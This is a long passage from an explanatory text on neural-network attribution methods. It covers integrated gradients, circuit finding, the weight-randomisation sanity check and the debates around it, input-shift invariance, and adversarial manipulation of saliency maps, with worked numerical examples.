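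Another problem with all three baselines is that the path passes through points that correspond to no word, such as the one halfway between the embedding of a mask and that of "good". The model never received such inputs in training. In *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (2021), Soumya Sanyal and Xiang Ren bend the path so that its intermediate points lie close to the embeddings of real words. Each point may then resemble a word, but the words at a given step may not form a sensible sentence.

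A path from zero can also cause problems because of layer normalisation, which rescales a list of numbers to a standard size. If a path scales up all the inputs to this operation together, the output is nearly the same at 10 per cent of their full size as at 90 per cent, and almost all of the change happens very close to zero. This may be one reason Makino and colleagues found that BERT's gradients were tiny along most of the path and large in a few narrow places.

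### Finding circuits inside a language model

The baseline can also be another real text. Researchers use such baselines to find circuits, the small sets of connections inside a model that carry out a particular task. They start with a clean prompt, such as "The capital of France is", and a corrupted prompt of the same length, such as "The capital of Italy is". A task score L measures how strongly the model prefers "Paris" to "Rome".

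The direct way to test a connection is to run the clean prompt, replace the value that the connection carries with its value from the corrupted prompt, and see how far L falls. This takes a separate run for each connection, and even a small model such as GPT-2 has tens of thousands of them. Edge attribution patching estimates all the effects at once by multiplying each change in value by a gradient. Like the plain gradient, it misses effects that have levelled off.

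Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, replaced the single gradient with an average along a path between the prompts. For a connection from component u to component v, the score is

score(u → v) = (z′_u − z_u) · (1/m) Σ_k ∂L(e′ + (k/m)(e − e′))/∂v

Here z_u and z′_u are the outputs of u on the clean and corrupted prompts, e and e′ are the prompts' embeddings, and k runs from 1 to m. The derivative is with respect to the input of v.

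Suppose a connection carries 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and L is the function from before that levels off at 1. Replacing the 2 with 0 lowers L by 1. The gradient at 2 is zero, so ordinary edge attribution patching predicts no change. Averaging the gradient at five evenly spaced points gives a score of −0.8.

Averaging helps even more if L measures how far the model's predictions have moved from those for the clean prompt. At the clean prompt, this distance is at its minimum of zero, so its gradient is zero for every connection. Ordinary edge attribution patching therefore can't rank the connections, but the averaged version can.

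The method isn't strictly IG, because the embeddings move in a straight line between the prompts but the values inside the model don't. The scores therefore needn't add up to the difference in L. Like a black pixel with a black baseline, a connection that carries the same value for both prompts gets a score of exactly zero. In the France and Italy example, the circuit would leave out connections that only carry the information that the question is about capitals, even if the model couldn't answer without them. The choice of corrupted prompt therefore determines which part of the task the circuit covers.

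Hanna and colleagues judged circuits by faithfulness, or how well the model still performs the task when every connection outside the circuit is disabled. The averaged method found more faithful circuits than ordinary edge attribution patching did, although both sets overlapped heavily with circuits that researchers had found by direct replacement.

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Aaron Mueller and colleagues published in 2025, compared circuit-finding methods across several tasks and language models. Edge attribution patching with IG was among the strongest. The other successful approach used optimisation to learn which connections to keep. In a shared task based on the benchmark later that year, three teams improved on the earlier results, mainly by combining methods and adding regularisation.

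## The weight-randomisation test and the disputes over it

The weight-randomisation test keeps the photograph and makes the network's weights random, whereas the insertion and deletion tests alter the photograph. Adebayo and colleagues, who introduced the test in 2018, reasoned that the weights hold what a network has learned, so a method that helps people find faults in a network must depend on them. Guided backpropagation failed the test. IG's result depended on whether its attributions were compared with or without their signs.

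### How the test works

Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights of trained networks in two ways. Cascading randomisation starts at the output layer and moves towards the input, randomising one more layer at each stage until no trained weights remain. Independent randomisation randomises a single layer and keeps the trained weights in all the others, which shows how much the saliency map depends on that layer.

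Their main network was Inception v3, trained on ImageNet. They randomised it in 17 stages, one block of layers at a time. They also tested a small convolutional network and a network with only dense layers on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (small greyscale images of clothing). They drew the new weights from a normal distribution with its tails cut off, and a uniform distribution gave the same results.

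They compared maps using Spearman's rank correlation, which ranks the pixels of each map from lowest to highest value and measures how well the rankings agree. The correlation is 1 if the rankings are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. They computed it once with signed values and once with absolute values.

For ImageNet photographs, they added two measures that compare patterns rather than single pixels. The structural similarity index (SSIM) slides a small window, here 5 by 5 pixels, over both maps. For the patches A and B inside the window, it computes

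SSIM = (2μ_A μ_B + C₁)/(μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁) × (2σ_AB + C₂)/(σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

where μ is a patch's mean and σ² its variance. The covariance σ_AB is positive if the two patches tend to be bright in the same places. The constants C₁ and C₂ keep the fractions stable when the other terms are close to zero. The average over all windows is 1 for identical maps.

The other measure uses histograms of oriented gradients (HOG). It divides each map into cells of 16 by 16 pixels and records how strongly the brightness changes in each direction within each cell. These gradients are changes in brightness across the map, not gradients of the network. Two maps have a high HOG similarity if they contain similar edges in similar places.

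Adebayo and colleagues compared random noise with the saliency maps of 50 photographs to find out what a low similarity score looks like. For the gradient, gradient times input and IG, every measure averaged within 0.005 of zero, so not just any two images would get a high score. But this comparison doesn't show how similar two smooth maps of the same photograph would be if a method did respond to the weights.

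### Results by method

The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially as the layers became random. SmoothGrad's map changed too, although *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a 2023 textbook, observes that it came to resemble a noisy edge drawing rather than pure noise. The guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps hardly changed in any of the networks, even with no trained weights left. Randomising layers independently gave the same pattern.

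Adebayo and colleagues also tested guided backpropagation on an Inception v4 network trained to estimate a child's age from an X-ray of the bones. The map from the trained network was almost indistinguishable from the map made with completely random weights. A doctor couldn't tell from the map alone whether the network had learned anything about bones.

Nie and colleagues proved that guided backpropagation recovers the image from random filters, which predicts this result. But in their experiments on VGG-16, the map kept more of the background when more of the convolutional layers were random. The map therefore depends partly on the weights in at least some networks.

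Grad-CAM passes the test less clearly than the summary suggests. On Inception v3, its SSIM scores were among the highest, close to those of guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM. Adebayo and colleagues nevertheless count it as sensitive to the weights. Its maps are coarse and smooth, which may give any two of them a high SSIM score.

### Why integrated gradients gives two answers

Randomising a network changes only one of the two factors in an IG attribution. The average slope along the path comes from the network, but the input minus the baseline comes from the image and stays fixed. Here is an example with four pixels:

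| | Pixel A | Pixel B | Pixel C | Pixel D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input minus baseline | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Average slope, trained network | 2 | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| IG, trained network | 0 | 0.1 | 2.7 | −2 |
| Average slope, random network | −1 | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| IG, random network | 0 | 0.3 | −1.8 | 1 |

Both networks rank the pixels in the same order by absolute attribution, so the rank correlation of the absolute values is 1. The rank correlation of the signed values is −0.8 because C and D have exchanged signs. Over a whole photograph, the random slopes agree in sign with the trained ones about half the time, which brings the signed correlation close to zero. The absolute map still shows the bird because pixels that differ strongly from the baseline tend to get large attributions in both networks.

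Adebayo and colleagues confirmed this by multiplying an image by random numbers instead of a gradient. The structure of the image dominated the product, especially when most of the image was black.

The paper also analyses a linear model, S = w · x. The gradient map is w, so random weights give pure noise. IG multiplies the input minus the baseline by w, pixel by pixel, which gives a noisy copy of the image. However, the paper prints w/2 instead of w in the IG formula, which halves the attributions and violates completeness. In the earlier example of two investments, the final capital is $115,000, so with a baseline of zero the attributions must add up to that amount. The printed formula would give $52,500 and $5,000, a total of $57,500.

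The error comes from an extra factor of α inside the integral. That factor would be correct for a derivative with respect to the original input, but IG uses the derivative at the point on the path. The argument about the test still holds, because halving every attribution changes neither the ranking of the pixels nor how the saliency map looks.

### The comparison with an edge detector

Adebayo and colleagues compared saliency maps of three photographs with the output of an edge detector, which uses no network. Guided backpropagation and its variants produced the maps most similar to that output, and their maps also changed least under randomisation. The researchers warn of confirmation bias. Someone who expects a network to recognise a bird by its shape will readily accept the bird's outline as an explanation, although an edge detector would draw the same outline regardless of the network.

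They also showed how the gradients of an untrained convolutional network can reveal edges. Their example applies one 3 by 3 filter and a ReLU, then sums the responses. A pixel's gradient depends only on which of the nine ReLUs around it are active. In an even area, the same ReLUs are active around every pixel, so the gradient is constant. Near an edge, the pattern of active ReLUs changes, and so does the gradient.

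A single row of pixels is enough to see this. Take the values 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 and a filter that subtracts each pixel's left neighbour from its right neighbour. The responses at the four inner positions are 0, 1, 1 and 0. Only the middle two ReLUs are active, and the gradient of their sum is

(0, −1, −1, 1, 1, 0)

In this example, the plain gradient, which passed the test in deep networks, is non-zero only around the step from dark to light. The example therefore shows that edges in a map needn't come from training. It doesn't explain why guided backpropagation preserves edges through many random layers when the plain gradient doesn't, but Nie and colleagues' theorem does.

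### The reply from the authors of integrated gradients

The dispute over IG began before the full paper appeared. *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), a workshop paper by the same group, reported that explanations from random and trained networks were similar both visually and numerically. Sundararajan and Taly, two of IG's three authors, replied in *A Note about* (2018). They repeated the IG experiment on MNIST and attributed the result to two choices in the analysis.

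Taking absolute values raised the rank correlation. When the signs were kept, the average correlation over 50 digits fell to zero as the layers became random. Including black pixels also raises the correlation, because they make up nearly 80 per cent of a typical MNIST image and always get zero attribution with a black baseline.

Suppose two ten-pixel maps are zero at the same eight pixels. The other two pixels have attributions of 1 and 2 in one map, and 2 and 1 in the other. The maps rank these two pixels in opposite order, yet their rank correlation across all ten pixels is 0.975. If two large maps share the same zero pixels but their positive values are unrelated, the correlation is about 0.86 when half the pixels are zero, and about 0.98 when 80 per cent are.

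Sundararajan and Taly then left out the black pixels but kept the absolute values. The correlation dropped sharply once the output layer was randomised, and levelled off at about 0.4. To see why it went no lower, they multiplied the digits by random vectors and compared the products, which had an average correlation of 0.424. The remaining similarity is therefore about what multiplying by the same digit would produce with no contribution from the weights.

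They also criticised how the maps were displayed. When they showed positive and negative attributions in separate colours, parts of an "8" switched sign as the layers were randomised. The trained network's attributions covered whole strokes, while those of the randomised networks looked disjointed. Scaling each map to its own minimum and maximum also hides how large the attributions are. By completeness, the attributions sum to the change in the score from baseline to input, which approached zero as randomisation destroyed the network's ability to recognise the digit.

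The full paper addresses some of these points by reporting correlations with and without signs and including ImageNet photographs, where far fewer pixels should match the baseline exactly. The bird is still visible in the absolute-value maps, so shared zeros can't be the whole explanation. Adebayo and colleagues also argue that people usually can't see a property like completeness in a picture, so it won't affect how they interpret one.

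The two groups largely agree on the numbers. IG's signed attributions depend on the weights, but a picture of their absolute values may not show whether the network was trained. Sundararajan and Taly claimed only that the experiment hadn't shown IG to be untrustworthy, and they agreed that the display of attributions needed more work.

### Removing the fixed factor, and testing on text

Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, tested the role of the fixed factor by computing IG on an Inception network with and without it. Removing the factor leaves only the average gradient along the path. Without it, the maps looked random from the third stage of cascading randomisation onwards, and their SSIM with the original map was almost half as high as with the factor. The signed rank correlation was close to zero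 for both versions.

These experiments used one photograph, with a check on ten, so the exact ratio means little. The result supports the explanation that IG's maps stay alike because IG multiplies the gradients by the image's difference from the baseline. But Kokhlikyan and colleagues point out that guided backpropagation has no such factor and still failed, so its failure needs a different explanation. They recommend looking at maps with and without the factor. The version without it can't replace IG, because its values no longer sum to the change in the score.

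The text experiment used BERT, trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Even ordinary IG responded to randomisation, with a median cosine similarity close to zero between attributions before and after. When IG's attributions are summed over a word's embedding, positive and negative terms can cancel, so the fixed input-minus-baseline factor leaves little trace in the total. Images differ because a pixel has at most three channels to sum, and in a photograph the factor forms a recognisable picture.

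In the image experiment, Kokhlikyan and colleagues also found that IG's attributions became much worse at predicting changes in the network's output after randomisation. They suggest that the random network's gradients fluctuated more, making the numerical integral less accurate. Part of the change in an IG map could therefore be integration error, which more steps along the path should reduce.

### Tasks on which guided backpropagation passes

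An MNIST image contains only a digit on a blank background. A correct map for a trained network highlights the digit, but a network with random weights also responds mainly to the digit, because there is nothing else in the image. The two maps can therefore look alike even if the method depends on the weights. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) argues that many ImageNet photographs have the same problem, because they contain a single object near the centre.

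They describe this as confounding. The choice of task affects both what the network learns and which images the researchers test it on. To separate the effect of the weights, they average over the tasks that an image x could belong to:

effect(x) = Σ_t P(t | x) · [map(x, network trained on task t) − map(x, random network)]

where P(t | x) is the probability of task t given the image. For a method to pass, it is enough that this effect isn't zero. The 2018 experiments looked only at standard tasks, and Yona and Greenfeld added tasks for which the map of a trained network should look different from that of a random one.

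In the simplest experiment, the researchers deleted the bottom half of each digit with a probability of one half and trained a network to detect the deletion. For a complete digit, this network's guided backpropagation map was clearly different from that of the network with random weights. In another experiment, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit. They trained one network to identify the added shape, if any, and another to identify the digit, and both reached 99 per cent accuracy. Guided backpropagation highlighted the shape for the first network and the digit for the second.

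They also placed pairs of small photographs side by side, for example an espresso and a baboon. One object in each pair came from a group of five classes that included espresso, and the other came from a second group that included baboons. The correct label was always the object from the first group, so the network had to ignore the other one. After training, a ResNet18 labelled about 77 per cent of the pairs correctly. Its guided backpropagation map highlighted only the espresso, whereas a random network's map covered both photographs. The plain gradient also passed all these tests.

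Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test gives no reason to prefer the gradient to guided backpropagation. They show example maps rather than measuring similarity, but the maps differ greatly, and the researchers knew which object the network had to use. Their evidence refutes the broad claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the weights.

If a network was trained to ignore baboons, a guided backpropagation map that leaves out the baboon doesn't refute the finding that the method is insensitive to the class. Such a network can learn convolutional filters that hardly respond to baboons. Guided backpropagation would then leave out the baboon for the same reason that it leaves out plain sky, whichever class score the user chose. A harder test would be to train one network to recognise both the baboon and the other object in the image, then make a separate map for each.

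### How noise earns a good score

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) starts from a conflict between weight randomisation and a second test, in which the image patches with the highest attributions are replaced by blurred copies and the fall in predicted probability is measured. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did much better on this second test than the gradient, gradient times input and IG, but worse under weight randomisation. The second test is imperfect too, because blurring patches produces unnatural images. Several of the researchers had helped to develop LRP, so they had a stake in the result, as IG's developers had in theirs.

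Part of Binder and colleagues' explanation concerns the similarity measures. Suppose two patches have the same mean, each has a variance of 1, and C₂ is 0.01. If the patches are identical, their covariance is 1 and so is the SSIM. If they are unrelated noise, their covariance is zero and the SSIM is 0.01/2.01, or about 0.005. Binder and colleagues proved that, as long as covariances aren't negative, no map can get a lower expected score than one with zero covariance. A method that ignored the network and drew a new random map each time would therefore do almost perfectly on the randomisation test.

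Rank correlation and the squared distance between maps have the same weakness. If both maps have an average squared value of 1, the distance between two unrelated maps with means near zero is about 2. The distances for the gradient and IG came close to 2. Their maps may have responded completely to the new weights, or they may have been noisy to begin with, and the distance would be about 2 in either case. Gradients in deep ReLU networks are known to resemble noise, so the gradient may score well on the test because of the same noise that SmoothGrad tries to reduce.

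Binder and colleagues also object to scaling each map by its largest value, because a single extreme pixel determines that value and makes comparisons unstable. They instead divide each map by the square root of its average squared value.

### What survives randomisation from the top

The rest of the critique concerns the order of randomisation. When only the upper layers are randomised, the lower ones still filter the image as they learned to. If they don't respond to a pixel, no layer above them can, whatever its weights. A correct map should leave that pixel dark before and after randomisation. Binder and colleagues show this with LRP maps of a VGG-16 with randomised upper layers. A lake surface and a lawn stayed dark, while the outlines of a fish and a golf ball stayed visible.

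Skip connections preserve even more of the signal, because part of it bypasses the randomised layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised single layers of a ResNet-34, the logits remained strongly correlated with the original ones. The network's output had changed only partly, so a saliency map that changed completely would have misrepresented it.

Strong activations also tend to remain important. Suppose a unit with new random weights receives two groups of activations, and every activation in the strong group is at least K times as large as any in the weak group. Each group's contribution is the sum of its activations multiplied by their weights. If the strong group's contribution is positive, the probability that the weak group's contribution is at least as large is no more than

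1/2 − (1/π) · arctan(K · √(n_L / n_S))

where n_L and n_S are the numbers of strong and weak activations. For groups of equal size and K = 10, this is about 3 per cent. With four times as many weak activations as strong ones, it is about 6 per cent. Parts of the image that strongly excite the last trained layer will therefore probably go on dominating the output. The proof covers a single unit, and the evidence for whole networks comes from example maps.

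Binder and colleagues conclude that researchers should use the test only to check whether a map changes at all, not to rank methods that pass. They suggest ignoring pixels to which the lower layers don't respond, or removing the part of the map that comes through skip connections, but admit that the corrections would have to differ between architectures. Randomising from the bottom up might also avoid the problem, because it destroys the strong activations first.

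The argument about trained lower layers can't explain guided backpropagation's result at the last stage of the 2018 experiment. Every layer was random by then, so the network had no learned features left, yet the map looked the same. The critique undermines the ranking of methods by their scores, but it doesn't affect this result.

### Two repaired versions of the test

Two of the same researchers helped write *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024), which proposed a smooth version and an efficient version of the test in an attempt to repair it.

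The smooth version of the test reduces the effect of noise in the maps on the apparent change. It adds random noise to the image 50 times, averages the 50 maps from the trained network, does the same for the randomised network, and compares the averages. When Hedström and colleagues applied it from the bottom layer up, the SSIM of gradient-based methods rose strongly, while that of guided backpropagation hardly changed. But the largest difference between any two methods narrowed only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16, and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. The noise that averaging removes therefore accounts for only a small part of the differences between methods.

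The efficient version doesn't compare the two maps with each other. It randomises the whole network at once and measures how much more complex the map becomes:

score = (H_random − H_trained) / H_trained

H is the entropy of the map's values. To compute it, the software sorts the values into bins and finds the share p_i of pixels in each bin:

H = −Σ_i p_i · log(p_i)

If 70 per cent of the pixels in a trained network's map fall in one of four bins and 10 per cent fall in each of the other three, H is 0.94. If the random network's map fills all four bins equally, its H is 1.39, and the score is 0.47. Hedström and colleagues expect a good method to have a positive score, because a random network's predictions are less certain and its map should contain less information.

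The two tests rank methods very differently. In the efficient version, guided backpropagation ranked above the gradient and SmoothGrad, reversing the conclusion of 2018. No method was best on all the networks and datasets. Random maps generally ranked lower than in the original test, as they should, but in some settings Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or one version of LRP ranked below them.

The reversal is weaker evidence for guided backpropagation than it appears. A gradient map is already noisy in a trained network, so its entropy has little room to rise. A guided backpropagation map can become more complex, and so score higher, just because the background returns in a random network, even though the method is recovering the image in both the trained and random networks. Entropy also ignores where the values are. If all of a map's bright pixels moved from a bird to the sky, it would score zero,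 the same as an unchanged map.

Hedström and colleagues also scored the reliability of the original test and its two repaired versions on a scale from 0 to 1, using 16 combinations of network, dataset and set of saliency methods. A reliable test should give stable results under small disturbances to the image or the network and different results under large ones. The original test scored between 0.52 and 0.69. The better of the two repaired versions in each combination scored between 0.55 and 0.74 and always beat the original, though sometimes by as little as 0.001. Each repaired version on its own scored below the original in four combinations. The repairs are modest improvements, and Hedström and colleagues warn against judging a method by any single measure.

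They add that every method's maps changed to some degree, so all the methods, including guided backpropagation, pass if any response to the weights is enough. This contrasts with the 2018 report of no change. Much of the disagreement is about how large a change has to be to count.

### Object detectors and recent uses

Researchers have extended the test to object detectors, networks that find objects in a photograph and draw a box around each. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) reports that explanations for one detector, EfficientDet-D0, passed. Like the results on text, this means that whether a method passes depends on both the method and the kind of network it is applied to.

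By 2025, the test was in routine use. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists it among the measures of fidelity to the model. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), which compares explanation methods for satellite and aerial images, uses the efficient version of the test.

Researchers often use the test to show that their new method works. *P-TAME* (2025) reports a sharp drop in SSIM when the layers of a ResNet-50 are randomised, and concludes that its method passes. The drop shows that the maps change, but noise would also produce a drop, so it is weak evidence of how good the maps are.

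*Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) shows how much the choice of layers matters. Its method explains why a network places two images, here a bee and a fly, close together or far apart. The test shuffled weights in four layers from the top down, from the bottom up and one layer at a time. Eleven of the twelve correlations with the original map were 0.30 or lower. The twelfth, from shuffling one layer by itself, was 0.92, so a test of that layer alone would have suggested that the method ignored the network.

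*How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability* (2026) applied the original, smooth and efficient versions of the test to Grad-CAM on a ConvNeXt, a ResNet50 and a VGG16 at different stages of training. All the scores were zero or very small and showed no trend as accuracy improved, and the paper concludes that these tests don't suit Grad-CAM. It treats a lower score as better in all three versions, but Hedström and colleagues define the efficient score so that higher is better. Near-zero scores would then be good on the original test but unimpressive on the efficient version. Grad-CAM's SSIM was among the highest in 2018, so its results have varied with the details of the test.

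### What a pass and a failure justify

A failure matters most when every layer is random and the map still looks the same. Such a map can't show whether the network has learned anything, so it is unsuitable for finding faults in the network or checking what training has changed. Guided backpropagation maps of ordinary photographs with one main object fail in this way. The highlighted pixels may still have mattered to the network, which may well recognise a bird by the outline that the map shows, but the map isn't evidence that it does.

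When only the upper layers are randomised, a map that changes little is weaker evidence against a method, because a correct map may need to stay partly the same. The result also depends on whether the map keeps the signs of the attributions. IG's signed attributions can pass the test when a picture of their absolute values fails, but this doesn't help a user who relies on the picture.

A method passes the test if its map changes when the network's weights are randomised. If the method is deterministic, the new weights must have caused the change. But the weights may have affected only the noise in the map, or only which parts of the image the lower layers let through. A method can therefore pass and still highlight the wrong pixels or give nearly the same map for every class. A larger change also isn't a reason to prefer one passing method to another.

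## Random labels, shifted inputs and altered images

Researchers have tested saliency methods by randomising a network's weights, which removes what it has learned. They have also tested them by changing the labels a network learns from, the numbers that encode its inputs, or the photograph itself.

### Training on random labels

Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a handwritten 3 might be labelled 7. They trained networks on these labels until accuracy on the training images exceeded 95 per cent. The networks could only do this by memorising the images, and their accuracy on new images was no better than chance. The researchers then compared these networks' saliency maps with those of networks of the same design trained on the true labels. If a network trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses produced the same maps as one trained on the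 true diagnoses, the maps could not explain how a scan relates to its diagnosis.

Adebayo and colleagues ran the random-label test on MNIST and Fashion MNIST, with a convolutional network and a dense one. The plain gradient maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation's map of a 0 changed visibly but still had positive values across most of the digit. IG's attributions also changed, particularly in sign, but the shape of the 0 remained clear. Adebayo and colleagues thought an analyst could mistake such a map for one from a properly trained network. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) points out that some numerical measures distinguished the two networks even where the pictures looked very similar.

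Sparse images such as MNIST digits exaggerate the similarity. With a black baseline, only the strokes can appear in an IG map. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) shows the same effect for gradient times input. In maps of a handwritten 3, the 3 was clearly visible whichever logit the map was computed for. The signs varied with the logit, and for "7" and "5", pixels that would belong to those digits were positive and the others were negative.

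A blank background, like plain sky, activates few filters, so guided backpropagation sends little signal back to it, even though the method doesn't multiply by the image. The effect should be weaker in photographs, which have fewer blank patches. Adebayo and colleagues saw similar results on Fashion MNIST, but its images also have a black background.

As with weight randomisation, a correct map of a digit could highlight the strokes for both networks. Yona and Greenfeld's paired photographs avoid this problem because the labels determined which photograph mattered. They also tested a ResNet18 with pretrained weights but no training on the pairs, and its guided backpropagation map covered both the espresso and the baboon. The baboon disappeared from the map only after training on the pairs, so guided backpropagation can respond to the labels when they determine which part of the image the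 network uses.

### Adding a constant to every input

The same image can be stored in different ways, for example with black as 0 and white as 1, or with black as −1 and white as 0. In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) argue that a saliency map shouldn't depend on this choice if the network's predictions don't, a property they call input invariance.

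To test it, they added a constant m to every input and cancelled it by changing the first layer's bias, the constant that the layer adds to each weighted sum. If a unit has weights w and bias b, its new bias is b − w · m, and

w · (x + m) + (b − w · m) = w · x + b

Every unit then computes the same value as before, so the two networks give the same output for corresponding images.

A network with two input pixels and one ReLU computes f(x) = ReLU(2x₁ + x₂). For an image with one white and one black pixel, (1, 0), it outputs 2. Subtracting 1 from every pixel changes the image to (0, −1). Adding a bias of 3 compensates for the shift, so the new network, ReLU(2x₁ + x₂ + 3), still outputs 2.

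| Method | Original encoding | Shifted encoding |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Guided backpropagation | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Gradient times input | (2, 0) | (0, −1) |
| IG, baseline of zeros | (2, 0) | (0, −1) |
| IG, black baseline | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |

Kindermans and colleagues found the same pattern on MNIST, using a network with three layers of 1,024 ReLUs and 98.3 per cent accuracy. Guided backpropagation passed because it uses only the weights and which ReLUs were active, and the shift changes neither. IG passed with a black baseline but failed with a baseline of zeros. Averaging over noisy copies of the input with SmoothGrad didn't help, because the average has the same fault as the underlying method.

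The failure with a zero baseline is mainly the user's fault. Zero means white in the shifted encoding, so one IG map explains the change from black and the other explains the change from white. Both maps satisfy completeness. If the user also shifts the baseline, IG gives the same map for any constant m, because (x + m) − (x′ + m) = x − x′ and each point on the new path has the same gradient as the corresponding point on the old one.

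Kindermans and colleagues also added a faint image to every input instead of a single number. With a checkerboard, IG failed even with a "black" baseline, defined as a uniform image of the lowest pixel value. But the counterpart of black in this encoding is the checkerboard, and IG would have passed with that as the baseline. They also designed a shift that made a hand-drawn cat appear in the map of a digit. For gradient times input, a pixel with a gradient of 0.5 needs a shifted value of 0.8 to get an attribution of 0.4. They limited the shift to 0.3 in either direction so that the digit stayed visible. The cat also appeared in the IG maps with both baselines.

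Kindermans and colleagues acknowledge that a person would notice a cat in a picture of a digit, but people might miss a similar pattern in audio or text. They argue more broadly that you can't tell from the map whether the baseline is unsuitable. They suggest undoing the shift by normalising the data before computing attributions, but say this wouldn't work for every transformation. The checkerboard and the cat are also less of a problem for convolutional networks, because a convolutional layer uses the same bias for a filter at every position and so generally can't cancel a shift that varies across the image.

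Passing this test is weak evidence for guided backpropagation. An edge detector would also produce the same picture after a uniform shift in brightness, because it responds only to differences between pixels, which the shift doesn't change.

### Small changes that move the map

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, compared a single network's saliency maps for two nearly identical photographs. They searched for changes to a photograph that were too small to see and kept the predicted class but altered the map. For a photograph of a trailer truck, such a change moved the focus of the map to a cloud above the truck.

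"Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile" tested the plain gradient, DeepLIFT and IG on 512 ImageNet photographs that a small network, SqueezeNet, classified correctly. When each pixel value was randomly raised or lowered by 8, presumably on the usual scale from 0 to 255, on average less than 30 per cent of the 1,000 highest-ranked pixels stayed in the top 1,000 for any of the three methods. Deliberate changes of the same size altered the saliency maps much more. IG's maps were the hardest to alter.

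The overlap figure overstates the harm from random changes, because the top 1,000 pixels are only about 2 per cent of an image and noise can easily reorder pixels near the cutoff. Ghorbani and colleagues report that random changes didn't substantially alter the overall shape of the maps.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, chose the new map in advance. For example, they altered a photograph of a dog so that its map matched the map of a cat. They tested six methods on VGG-16, including IG and guided backpropagation, with 100 photographs for each. For all six, the new maps closely resembled the chosen ones. Every photograph kept its predicted class, and the network's output typically changed by only about 0.001. They got similar results on three other networks.

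Guided backpropagation maps hardly changed in the earlier panda example, where the pixels were altered to change the prediction. Dombrowski and colleagues showed that the maps can change greatly when an image is altered to change the map itself, so a map that is insensitive to the class can still be unstable.

### The curvature explanation

All images with the same score form a surface, and the gradient at each image is perpendicular to it. Where the surface bends sharply, a short step along it keeps the score the same but changes the gradient's direction. In a ReLU network, the surface is made of flat pieces that meet at kinks, so the gradient can change abruptly where they meet.

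The function F = max(x₁, x₂) has such a kink, and a network can compute it as x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). Its output is 1.01 at both (1, 1.01) and (1.01, 1), but its gradient is (0, 1) at the first point and (1, 0) at the second. IG attributions with a baseline of (0, 0) also change abruptly, as they did for the minimum function.

Dombrowski and colleagues studied what happens when a smooth curve replaces each ReLU. They used the softplus function,

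softplus(x) = (1/β) · log(1 + exp(βx))

which is close to a ReLU when β is large and bends more gently when β is small. In the example, the gradients are:

| Activation | At (1, 1.01) | At (1.01, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Softplus, β = 100 | (0.27, 0.73) | (0.73, 0.27) |
| Softplus, β = 1 | (0.50, 0.50) | (0.50, 0.50) |

They proved a general limit for softplus networks. If n(p) is the gradient at image p, scaled to length 1, and q is a nearby image with the same score, then

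‖n(p) − n(q)‖ ≤ β · C · d(p, q)

where d is the distance between the images along the surface and C depends on the network's weights. The proof requires that the gradient not become too small. It covers only the gradient map, though their experiments suggest that something similar holds for other methods.

Ghorbani and colleagues add that images are vulnerable because they contain so many numbers. Suppose a score depends on a weighted sum w · x, and every pixel value changes by ε in the direction that increases the sum. The sum then rises by ε times the total of the absolute weights. If w has length 1 and consists of 150,528 equal weights, the sum rises by 388ε. The smaller images of CIFAR-10 were indeed harder to manipulate.

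They also argue that these results don't show that the saliency methods are broken. The gradient correctly describes the network at both images, but the network itself behaves differently at each. This defence also works for IG, whose attributions correctly divide the change in score for either image. It works less well for guided backpropagation, because its maps generally aren't the gradient of any single function of the image.

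### Smoothing the map

Dombrowski and colleagues counter this manipulation by computing the map on a copy of the network with softplus activations and a β of about 1, while the original network still makes the predictions. Lowering β recovered the original maps from manipulated photographs, and all six methods became harder to manipulate, even when the attack targeted the smoothed map. SmoothGrad gave similar protection but needs 10 to 50 backward passes instead of one.

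Stability isn't enough by itself. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, measure it by the largest change in the map when the image moves by at most a distance r. A method that returned the same map for every image would get a perfect score. They therefore also measure infidelity, or how badly a map A predicts the effect of larger changes I to the image:

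infidelity = average over I of [I · A − (F(x) − F(x − I))]²

The maximum function shows why smoothing can reduce both measures. At (1, 1.01), lowering x₁ by 0.2 doesn't change the output, and lowering x₂ by 0.2 reduces it by 0.01. The plain gradient (0, 1) predicts falls of 0 and 0.2, so its infidelity is 0.018. The smoothed gradient (0.50, 0.50) predicts a fall of 0.1 both times, so its infidelity is 0.009. For changes smaller than 0.01, however, the plain gradient predicts the change in output exactly, while the smoothed gradient doesn't.

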